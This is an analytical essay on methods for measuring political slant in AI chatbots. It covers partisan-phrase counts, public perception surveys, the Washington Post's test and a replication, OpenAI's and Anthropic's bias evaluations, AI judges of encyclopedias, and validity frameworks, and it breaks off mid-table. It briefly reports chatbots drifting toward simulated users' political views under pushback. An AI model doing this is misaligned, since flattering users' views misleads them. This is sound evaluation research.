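RightwingGPT's score gives some reason for doubt. The model gave mostly right-leaning policy recommendations and scored on the right in political quizzes, yet its vocabulary was only slightly Republican. Rozado offers two possible explanations. LeftwingGPT may be more slanted than RightwingGPT, or Republicans in Congress may use less ordinary language. Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican phrases such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, a neutral text would score left of zero, and a moderately right-wing one could score close to zero. Rozado calls the second explanation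 speculative because it is hard to establish what counts as everyday language.

One pair of phrases for the inheritance tax, "estate tax" and "death tax", supports this explanation. In 2005, Democrats in Congress said "estate tax" 5.6 times for every "death tax", while Republicans said it about 0.13 times. The midpoint between the parties, taken as the geometric mean of the two ratios, is 0.84. In the same year, according to Gentzkow and Shapiro, the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the conservative *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often. On this pair alone, the *Post* looks further left than the Democrats in Congress, and even the *Washington Times* falls slightly on the Democratic side. A simpler explanation is that "estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so journalists use it whatever their politics, and chatbots probably do too.

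The filter based on the *New York Times* could also affect the two lists differently. If the *Times* avoids some Republican slogans, the filter would remove them, and weaker phrases would take their places on the list. This effect is probably small because the limit of 200,000 phrases is generous, but repeating the test with a mix of newspapers would show whether it is. Gentzkow and Shapiro based their filter on a large database of many newspapers.

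A more direct way to find the neutral point would be to have people from both parties answer the same prompts in writing, then score what they wrote. If their answers averaged −0.05, a chatbot scoring −0.05 would have no measured lean relative to them.

### Phrases that change parties

Party vocabulary can change within a few years. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, analysed speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. They estimated how often each party used a phrase in every 100,000 phrases it spoke:

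| Phrase | Session | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum wage | 1987–1988 | 37 | 19 |
| American people | 2007–2008 | 230 | 278 |
| American people | 2015–2016 | 327 | 205 |

"Minimum wage" was one of the ten most Republican phrases in the 1987–1988 session of Congress, but Rozado counts it as Democratic. "American people" went from the ten most Democratic phrases to the ten most Republican ones in eight years. A chatbot that often mentions the American people would look more Democratic when scored with a word list from 2007 than with one from 2015.

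Gentzkow and colleagues also found that some phrases, including "job creator", were partisan only for a short time. Rozado's list of Republican phrases includes "job creators".

Rozado combined 13 years of speeches, so the lists reflect the parties' average language over that period rather than their language at the time of the test. The parties' language was also diverging. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), a study of more than seven million social media posts and newsletters by members of Congress, found that their messages became more partisan and more negative between 2009 and 2022. Using a shorter, more recent period would make the lists more current but the counts less reliable. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* used a short, recent period, replacing the 2005 word list of earlier studies with one from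 2021.

### What the AllSides check supports

Rozado tested the method on a million news articles that 48 outlets published between 2017 and 2023, grouped by outlet and year. The groups' phrase scores had a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets. Most of those ratings come from small panels. Peterson found the same correlation between AllSides' ratings and those of Ad Fontes Media, whose analysts read the outlets' articles.

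This is good evidence that phrase counts can put American news outlets in roughly the right political order. The estimated correlation is less precise than the number of articles suggests, because the same outlet can appear up to seven times and its results from different years are not independent. With 48 independent outlets, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.67 and 0.88.

A newspaper's choice of subjects is also part of its slant. If its editors often run stories about gun violence and rarely about the southern border, a slant score can reasonably reflect that choice. In the chatbot test, however, Rozado chose the subjects. A correlation that depends partly on editors' choices therefore provides little evidence of how well the method works when the researcher chooses the subjects.

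In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) scored more than 400,000 episodes from six American stations for partisanship. ABC, CBS and NBC scored close to neutral, partly because they spent about 75% of their airtime on crime and a mixed category that included weather and sport. These two categories were the least partisan on every station.

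The same study also suggests that the method may not carry over from one kind of text to another. Dutta and colleagues built a phrase model from congressional speeches from 2015 and 2016. On speeches not used to build it, the model's estimates of members' ideology correlated at 0.85 with scores based on their votes. On 250 segments of television news, its estimates correlated at only 0.225 with the ratings of three trained people.

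The length of the segments explains some of the drop. Each had about 800 words, so it could contain only a few of the 1,000 phrases, while a year of articles contains thousands of uses. But a different word-choice method, which compared cable news with broadcast news instead of with Congress, had a correlation of 0.82 with the same raters on 224 of the segments. Short texts can therefore contain enough clues, although this method may have worked partly by detecting the stations' habits. Congressional speech seems to be a poor guide to partisan language on television, and it could be a poor guide to partisan language in chatbot prose too.

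The correlation of 0.80 also can't show where the neutral point is. It could be set at the average phrase score of the outlets that AllSides rates Center. But then "left of neutral" would mean left of those outlets, and any error in AllSides' ratings of them would move the neutral point for chatbots.

Even without that step, the case for the method depends on AllSides, because its ratings are the main evidence that the phrase scores measure slant in news. Rozado didn't use those ratings to choose the phrases. But if AllSides' reviewers rate an outlet further right because it writes "illegal immigrants", the correlation between the ratings and the phrase scores partly shows that both respond to vocabulary. Human ratings of the chatbots' own answers would be a more relevant check.

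### Separating wording from topic and chance

Methods from the 2019 study by Gentzkow and colleagues can reduce two of these problems. They measured partisanship as the probability a neutral listener would assign to a speaker's true party after hearing one phrase, where 0.5 means the phrase gives no information about the party. They then sorted phrases into 22 topics and calculated how much a listener would learn from the topic alone and how much from word choice within a topic.

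Wording within topics was a much better indicator of a speaker's party than the choice of topic. It also accounted for most of the sharp rise in partisanship since the early 1990s. This is a point in favour of phrase counts, because it means the parties' language differs even when they discuss the same topic.

A researcher could compare a chatbot's phrases only within a topic, such as "estate tax" with "death tax" in answers about inheritance. Asking more questions about guns would then no longer change the score. But a chatbot that said "estate tax", the tax's legal name, would still look Democratic, so the method wouldn't show which score is neutral.

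The other problem is chance. Suppose both parties are equally likely to use any given phrase, but there are so many possible phrases that none comes up twice. Every phrase in the transcript will then come from only one party, and a simple count will make the parties look completely different.

To see how serious this was, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned members of Congress to parties at random and repeated their calculations. The results should have been close to 0.5, but the uncorrected method gave much higher figures. It also suggested that speech had been even more partisan in the distant past. The researchers tried two corrections:

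- When scoring a speaker, they judged how partisan each phrase was from everyone else's speeches. A phrase that only one person had used could then no longer count as evidence about that person's party.
- They shrank the estimated difference between the parties on each phrase towards zero unless the data strongly supported it.

Both corrections brought the random-party results close to 0.5. Under the second correction, a listener who heard a one-minute speech would, on average, have had 54% confidence in the speaker's true party in 1873–1875, 57% in 1989–1990 and 73% in 2007–2009.

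Chance probably had little effect on Rozado's word lists, because 13 years of speeches provide a lot of data and the chi-squared formula gives low scores to rare phrases. It could affect the models' scores more, because a few thousand answers will contain many of the 2,000 phrases only once or not at all. This makes a model look further from both parties than it is. Subtracting one party's divergence from the other's should remove much of this error. To measure how much remains, researchers could shuffle the party labels, rebuild the lists and score the same answers again. If the shuffled lists often gave scores as far from zero as the real lists did, the real scores would be weak evidence of a lean.

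Newer methods can learn from whole texts instead of phrase lists. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for partisan language in the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Tam found a pattern that ranks a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing this pattern as the model wrote changed its output in a consistent way. This shows that the model can distinguish the parties' language and that the difference affects what it writes. It doesn't show which party the model's output favours, and since the pattern comes from politicians' tweets, it may reflect their favourite topics as well as their wording.

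### One index from four methods

Rozado also combined the vocabulary score with three other measures:

- **Policy recommendations.** A language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. All the chat models' recommendations were mostly left-leaning.
- **Sentiment.** GPT-4o mini also labelled each comment on a public figure as negative, neutral or positive. The chat models tended to be more positive about people on the left.
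- **Quizzes.** Each model took three political quizzes ten times, including the Political Compass Test. The chat models scored left of centre on average.

To put the measures on a common scale, Rozado standardised each one:

Z = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation

The index is the plain average of a model's four Z values. By this measure, Google's Gemma 1.1 2B was the least biased chat model, followed by xAI's Grok Beta and Mistral 7B. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most biased, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the second most biased. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might have produced a different ranking.

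Averaging works well against errors that affect only one method. If the errors in all four methods are unrelated and the same size, the typical error in the average is half as large. A model that scored badly on vocabulary because it kept repeating "voting rights" would have three other results to offset that one.

Averaging reduces errors much less when the methods share them. If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error would fall by only about a fifth. Rozado's vocabulary score used the same texts as the policy and sentiment scores, so an unbalanced set of prompts could affect three of the four methods. GPT-4o mini labelled the texts for the policy and sentiment scores. If it tended to call centrist recommendations left-leaning and to read comments about Republicans as negative, both scores would move left.

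Standardising also removes the neutral point. Three models that score −5, −4 and −3 get Z values of −1, 0 and +1, and so do three that score +3, +4 and +5. An index value of zero therefore means that a model is average for the group, not that it is neutral. The index can rank the models, but the claim that they lean left depends on the original four results, each of which has its own neutral point.

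## Are human panels or AI judges a better standard?

The most direct way to find out which way a chatbot's answer leans is to have someone read and rate it, without relying on outlet ratings, quiz keys or lists of partisan phrases. The reader can be a member of the public, a reporter or another language model, and the result depends on who reads the answer and what they look for.

### What 10,007 Americans saw

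Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed Americans pairs of answers without the models' names and asked about their partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people. If the assessments were spread evenly, each question would have about 6,000, but each pairing of two models on a question would have only about 22, so the overall averages are much more precise than any single comparison.

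*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Democrats saw a slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, and Republicans in those of all eight.

Readers perceived the strongest left lean in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. The perceived lean of OpenAI's models was four times as large as that of Google's, which was the weakest. On average, readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This seems inconsistent with the counts by party, because the Democrats' seven companies must include Google or DeepSeek, but the two results may come from different calculations.

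The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence. A Republican might call an answer biased just because it is to the left of their own view, but that can't explain why a Democrat would call the same answer left-leaning. The raters also didn't see the models' names, so a company's reputation could not directly affect the scores, as a news outlet's reputation can when a panel recognises the outlet.

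The researchers also tried telling the models to be neutral. Without that instruction, an Alibaba model called for an end to the death penalty because people deserve a second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. With the instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Respondents found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality. The change in perceived slant was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

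### Is perceived slant the same as slant?

Readers can see bias in an accurate statement. If a chatbot says that vaccines don't cause autism, someone who believes they do may rate the answer as slanted, and a survey of perceptions will record a slant.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results. Most of their questions involved trade-offs between values, which facts alone can't settle, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw a slant. The point about values is convincing for a question such as whether to keep the death penalty. Agreement between the parties is weaker evidence, because it shows that readers associate an answer with the left, but not that the answer is unfair. A Democrat may rate a statement about climate change as left-leaning because Democrats often say it, and still believe it is true and fair.

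Hall accepts part of this objection. He told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions. He also said readers might see bias in a chatbot that adopted the tone of just stating facts. The team planned to test questions with clearer factual answers.

Perceptions of slant may also depend on tone. The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Researchers could test this by changing the hedges while keeping the arguments fixed. For example, they could take an answer that gives three arguments for abolishing the death penalty and one against, and add only an opening sentence calling the issue complex. If readers rated the second version as more neutral, their ratings would partly reflect the hedging.

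A company that wants people in both parties to trust its chatbot has reason to measure perceived slant, which may differ from what the company's own test finds. OpenAI researchers told Axios in October 2025 that the public probably perceived more bias in the company's models than their test detected.

### The Washington Post's test

For the Washington Post in June 2026, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reused the questions from the perceived-slant study but replaced the public with a reporter. The reporter marked phrases that supported left-leaning or right-leaning positions, then classed each answer as left, right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for all six models:

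| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini never did, and it presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so Claude and Grok differ by just one answer. The Post also asked every question five times and found the shares stayed fairly stable.

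This method records whether each side's arguments appear, but not how much weight they get. A chatbot that always described both sides and then recommended the left-wing policy would count as perfectly balanced.

The method also requires someone to decide which answer belongs to which side. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and so was counted as presenting both sides. But many Republicans would reject conquest too, so a model that argues only against it is not necessarily favouring Democrats. The Decoder adds that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

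Both Brookings quizzes placed Gab's Arya firmly on the right, but in the Post's later test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed Arya between the tests, or Arya may choose conservative options on a quiz but write liberal prose. If neither is true, at least one of the tests has failed a known-groups check.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which is usually with more room for context. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, without using the first person or adding a title.

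### How much came from the instructions?

A critic of the Post's method repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first with the same instructions and then with fewer restrictions. In this table, "system prompt" means the instructions a model receives before the user's question. The word limit was one of those instructions.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
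|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | Similar to the Post's result | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without a system prompt or questions on fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

Under the last set of conditions, GPT-5.5 included arguments from both sides in 81.1% of its answers, and Claude did so in all of its answers.

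GPT-5.5's figure fell by 64 points, and removing the instructions accounts for 46 of them, although the instructions contained nothing about politics. A 30-word answer has little room for a second side. The instruction about the title may also have mattered, because the word "essay" could prompt a model to argue for one position. The critic found some support for this, but the differences between versions of that instruction were within the margin of error.

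The problem may affect the perceived-slant study too. Schaul reports that Westwood and Hall used the same instructions with a higher word limit, so some of the slant that the 10,007 respondents saw may have come from telling the models to write something like a school essay. Repeating the survey with answers written without those instructions would show how much.

The critic's filter for fringe positions is also a choice of reference standard. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Judging by the percentages, it appears to have kept 19 of the 30 questions, each asked five times. If so, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 36 times out of 55 (65%) on the discarded questions and 15 times out of 95 (16%) on the rest. All of Claude's left-only answers were on discarded questions.

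Dropping the question about conquest is easy to defend, because a position that few Republicans hold is a poor stand-in for the right. But the 30% threshold is arbitrary, and lowering it could bring back questions on which GPT-5.5 gave only one side, while raising it could remove more of them. The filter also makes current party opinion part of the standard, so the same chatbot answers could score differently if Republican voters changed their minds about tariffs. The unfiltered result, 34.0%, avoids this problem but includes questions that don't divide the parties.

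The critic then had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers in more detail. They rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers as showing at least some preference for the left, but only 21.1% as failing to treat right-leaning arguments substantively. For Claude's answers, the figures were 29.5% and zero. On overall leaning, they rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, including 10.5% solidly left, and 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed.

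The share of GPT-5.5's answers that leaned left was 16%, 67% or 73%, depending on the scoring rule. GPT-5.5 was more left-leaning than Claude under every rule. The replication therefore supports that comparison, but undermines any single figure for how far either model leans.

### OpenAI's distance from its own standard

A test OpenAI published in October 2025 measures departures from objectivity in any direction. It has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral prompt on the southern border is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative prompt contains a claim that the country is being invaded and a question about why the military isn't making the borders safer.

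An AI judge, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for OpenAI's five kinds of bias, such as lopsided coverage and opinions stated as the model's own. It gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. To check the judge, OpenAI wrote reference answers that illustrate the objectivity rules in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The standard is therefore OpenAI's own idea of an objective answer.

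OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers did not score zero, which makes the 30% reduction that OpenAI announced for GPT-5 harder to interpret. Suppose the reference answers average 0.05, an older model scores 0.10 and a newer one scores 0.07. The newer model's score is 30% lower, but its distance from the reference answers has fallen by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02.

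OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't show how common bias is in the political ones. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, or 10% if one in 1,000 were political.

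Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, but in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, models changed their quiz answers much more for self-described conservatives. These findings are compatible because Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far an answer moved from the model's usual one, while OpenAI measured how far an answer fell short of the company's standard. A model that normally leaned left could change its answers a lot for a conservative and end up closer to neutral.

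GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models tested, so it judged its own answers. If it missed a kind of bias when judging, that bias could appear in its answers without affecting the score. These results predate GPT-5.5, so they don't conflict with the Post's figure of 80%.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company's test of equal treatment, which uses 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics. The nine task types include persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original study, checks whether the two answers in each pair show similar depth, engagement and quality of evidence. It also records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges opposing views.

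These measures can rank the models differently. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, compared with 34% for Grok 4. Llama 4 scored by far the lowest for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok 4.

The Claude models ran with instructions to be even-handed in their system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, which weakens the comparison between Claude and GPT-5.

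Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness with no system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. On 1,350 pairs, the even-handedness scores mean about 23 failures for the newer model and 69 for the older one. With so few failures left, the test has little room to show further improvement or to separate the best models. Anthropic also updates the evaluation, so the 98.3% is not strictly comparable with the 2025 scores.

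Anthropic checked whether the choice of judge mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. A rate of 92% is less impressive than it seems, because most pairs pass. If two judges each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

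The two judges' scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86. But there were only six models, and one scored far below the rest, so this is weak evidence that the judges would agree on the order of the other five.

The biggest gap between the judges was for Llama 4. Anthropic looked at individual cases and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said the issue was complex instead of doing what the user asked, while Claude marked such pairs as failing.

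### How the methods rank the same companies

Three of the tests include models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company Vetto puts models in scenarios with simulated users who hold different political views, and a panel of four AI models decides whether the tested models pass. The table uses Vetto's pass rates for a single attempt. Lower figures are better in the Post's test, and higher figures are better in the others.

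| Company | Anthropic's test (2025), even-handedness | The Post's test (2026), left-only answers | Vetto's test, scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro preview) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 72% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 57% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 34% (GPT-5.5) |

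Grok ranked above Claude, and Claude above GPT, in all three tests, though Grok and Claude were nearly tied in two of them. Google's models ranked first in Anthropic's and the Post's tests but last in Vetto's.

A change of version is unlikely to explain Gemini's fall, since the Post and Vetto both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Vetto used a preview. The tests measure different skills, and a chatbot can be good at summarising two sides but poor at holding its position when someone pushes back. In the Post's test, Gemini gave both sides when it had to answer one question in 30 words. Vetto's simulated users kept arguing, and the most common failure was drifting towards the user's view.

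Some of the other differences could come from model updates. In the perceived-slant study, published in May 2025, readers placed xAI's models second furthest to the left. In the Post's test a year later, Grok 4.3 gave fewer left-only answers than any model except Gemini. Brookings and the New York Times both found that Grok moved right during 2025. DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral in the perceived-slant study and gave 70% left-only answers in the Post's test. This is not good evidence that they moved left, because the tests used different versions of the models and different answer lengths.

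### Four AI judges and two encyclopedias

An AI judge's strictness can affect a result more than the text it judges. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world who had served in government. xAI generates Grokipedia with Grok. Four models rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy.

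The average bias in this table ignores direction, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Average bias, Grokipedia | Average bias, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

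All four judges found Grokipedia more biased than Wikipedia, including Grok, the model that wrote it. But Claude rated 85% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, while DeepSeek rated 16% as biased. If DeepSeek had rated only Grokipedia and Claude only Wikipedia, Grokipedia would have looked far more neutral.

Which judge's scores show the largest gap between Grokipedia and Wikipedia depends on whether the gap is measured in points or percentages. Claude's average bias scores differ the most in points (0.24), and Vlahos and colleagues warn that using only Grok and DeepSeek would probably understate the gap. DeepSeek's scores differ the most in percentage terms, with Grokipedia scoring 60% higher than Wikipedia, compared with 34% higher in Claude's scores.

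The four judges gave an article the same rating only 24% of the time. Their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time, which Vlahos and colleagues take as evidence that the judges largely agreed on direction. But this standard is easy to meet when some judges choose "neutral" so often, because a judge that rated everything neutral would be within one point of every rating except the two extremes.

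Vlahos and colleagues' more informative result is that Grokipedia was more favourable than Wikipedia to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia was more favourable to those from parties that supported LGBT equality. An AI judge that rated every article too favourably by the same amount couldn't produce this pattern, because the error would cancel out in the comparison. The AI judges only rated how favourable each article was. They didn't have to decide who was left-wing or right-wing, because the politicians' ideology came from scores that human experts had given their parties.

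A preference that all four judges share could still affect the result. Language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia, so they may have learned to treat its style as the standard for neutral writing. Vlahos and colleagues removed the Wikipedia-based definition from the instructions for a sample of articles, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The definition was therefore not responsible for most of the ratings, but the judges could still have acquired a preference in training. The researchers did not compare the ratings with those of human readers.

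### When an AI judge can stand in for people

AI judges match people closely on narrow questions. The Post's reporter and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model agreed on 98% of answers when judging whether each one contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. In the replication, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels. A researcher who only needs to know which sides an answer mentions can reasonably use a model to sort thousands of answers and have a person check a sample.

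Judgements of degree are less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 disagreed mainly about answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, which Fable 5 more often counted as presenting both sides. Models from the same company can also differ in strictness, as another Claude model, Opus 4.6, was by far the strictest judge of the encyclopedias. Judges can also have their own lean, and the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning.

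Predicting how the public will see an answer is harder still. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models were poor at judging whether people would see another model's answer as biased. Hall told Harrison in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Newer models may do better, but agreement among them would not show it. Anthropic's AI judges agreed with each other more often than its human graders did, but that may only mean the models had learned similar habits.

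Large surveys are too expensive to run for every new model, as Hall acknowledges. He suggests surveying small groups of users periodically and training AI judges on their responses. For this to work, the judges would have to predict Democrats' and Republicans' ratings separately, on answers that were not in the training data. A judge that predicted only the overall average could miss an answer that one party saw as fair and the other as badly slanted.

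## What would a defensible measure require?

In one retest of GPT-5.5, the share of answers that leaned left ranged from 16% to 73% depending on the scoring rule, because each rule measured something different. Political scientists and psychologists have had the same problem measuring concepts such as democracy and intelligence, and their methods also work for political slant.

### Two kinds of disagreement

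The steps from concept to score that Wallach and colleagues applied to AI come from Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001). Adcock and Collier separate disputes about a definition from disputes about how to measure it, and they judge a measure only against the definition its researcher adopted. For example, people who disagree about whether a chatbot should give both parties equal space are disputing the definition. They can still agree on how well an AI judge detects unequal space, which is a question about measurement that a few hundred test cases could answer.

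Adcock and Collier also want more than a one-sentence definition. "Favours neither side" doesn't specify who the sides are, which questions count, or whether a true statement can favour one of them. They advise researchers to defend a definition by how well it fits the purpose of the study, not by claiming it is the word's true meaning. A company that wants customers from both parties and a newspaper that wants accurate election answers could reasonably choose different definitions.

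### Several traits, several methods

Even with a clear definition, a score can reflect the wrong thing. Every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method, so Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In one old study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

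The table below uses invented figures to illustrate a test of political slant measures. An AI judge and a panel of readers from both parties each score 300 news articles without seeing the outlets' names. They score slant (higher means further right), unreliability (higher means more unsupported claims) and topic (higher means more about immigration). Figures in brackets show how consistent each method's scores are when it is repeated. Bold figures compare the two methods on the same trait.

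| | AI: slant | AI: unreliability | AI: topic | Readers: slant | Readers: unreliability | Readers: topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: slant | (0.95) | | | | | |
| AI: unreliability | 0.40 | (0.90) | | | | |
| AI: topic | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.97) | | | |
| Readers: slant | **0.45** | 0.20 | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Readers: unreliability | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Readers: topic | 0.55 | 0.20 | **0.90** | 0.25 | 0.10 | (0.95) |

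Campbell and Fiske set four tests for such a table:

- The bold figures should be well above zero, and they are.
- Each bold figure should be higher than any correlation in its row or column that involves a different trait and a different method. Slant fails, because the AI judge's slant scores correlate at 0.45 with the readers' slant scores but at 0.55 with their topic scores.
- Each bold figure should be higher than the correlations between that trait and the others when one method measures both. Slant fails again, because the AI judge's slant and topic scores correlate at 0.60.
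- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used. They are, with slant and topic always the closest pair.

A researcher who had calculated only the 0.45 correlation would have reported moderate agreement between the AI judge and people. The full table shows that the judge partly treats immigration as a right-wing subject. It still detects some slant, since its correlation with readers is about 0.39 after adjusting for the readers' topic scores. The judge's near-perfect agreement with itself doesn't show that it is accurate, because it makes the same mistake each time.

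A measure can also correlate too highly with measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. There was little sign that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Real measures of political ideology can agree less than the invented ones. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used two dictionary-based methods to score the ideology of 356 users from their writing, one of them based on the politicians they mentioned. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.31.

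Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they found that using the same AI judge predicted whether two benchmarks ranked the models alike far better than being meant to measure the same concept did.

They also found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly.

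Two tests of political slant could likewise agree just because both use AI judges. Agreement between an AI-judged test and a survey of voters would be much stronger evidence that both measure slant.

Researchers seldom make these checks. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 influential papers that used language-processing tools to measure social concepts. None fully showed that its score was distinct from things like topic and style, and only one fully showed that its score agreed with an independent measure.

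### Four standards of neutrality

Correlations can show that a score measures what its designers intended, but not what they should have set out to measure. For slant, that depends on which standard of neutrality they adopt, and there are at least four serious candidates.

Anthropic defends equal treatment of matching requests and tests for it directly with paired prompts. According to eWeek, Anthropic also trains Claude to describe political views so accurately that the people who hold them would accept the description.

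AllSides rates news outlets against the midpoint of public opinion, which it defines by the average judgement of Americans. The study in which 10,007 Americans rated chatbot answers comes close to applying this standard to AI. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) object in *NewsBench* that neither opinion polls nor untrained raters provide a validated standard for the quality of news.

Ad Fontes Media puts the zero point of its bias scale between today's two parties but doesn't claim this is the best position. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) defend a different kind of balance in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They divide people by their position on each issue instead of by party, and call an answer neutral if approval from both sides is equal and as high as possible.

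OpenAI's standard is closest to fidelity to evidence. The company links objectivity to a principle it calls "Seeking the Truth Together". MediaPost quotes OpenAI as saying that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant", so a model may match a user's tone but must not change its reasoning, coverage or facts.

Stray and colleagues contrast a factual question, whether climate change is occurring, with a question of values, whether to favour carbon taxes. The standards require different answers:

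| Standard | Is climate change occurring? | Should the government tax carbon? |
|---|---|---|
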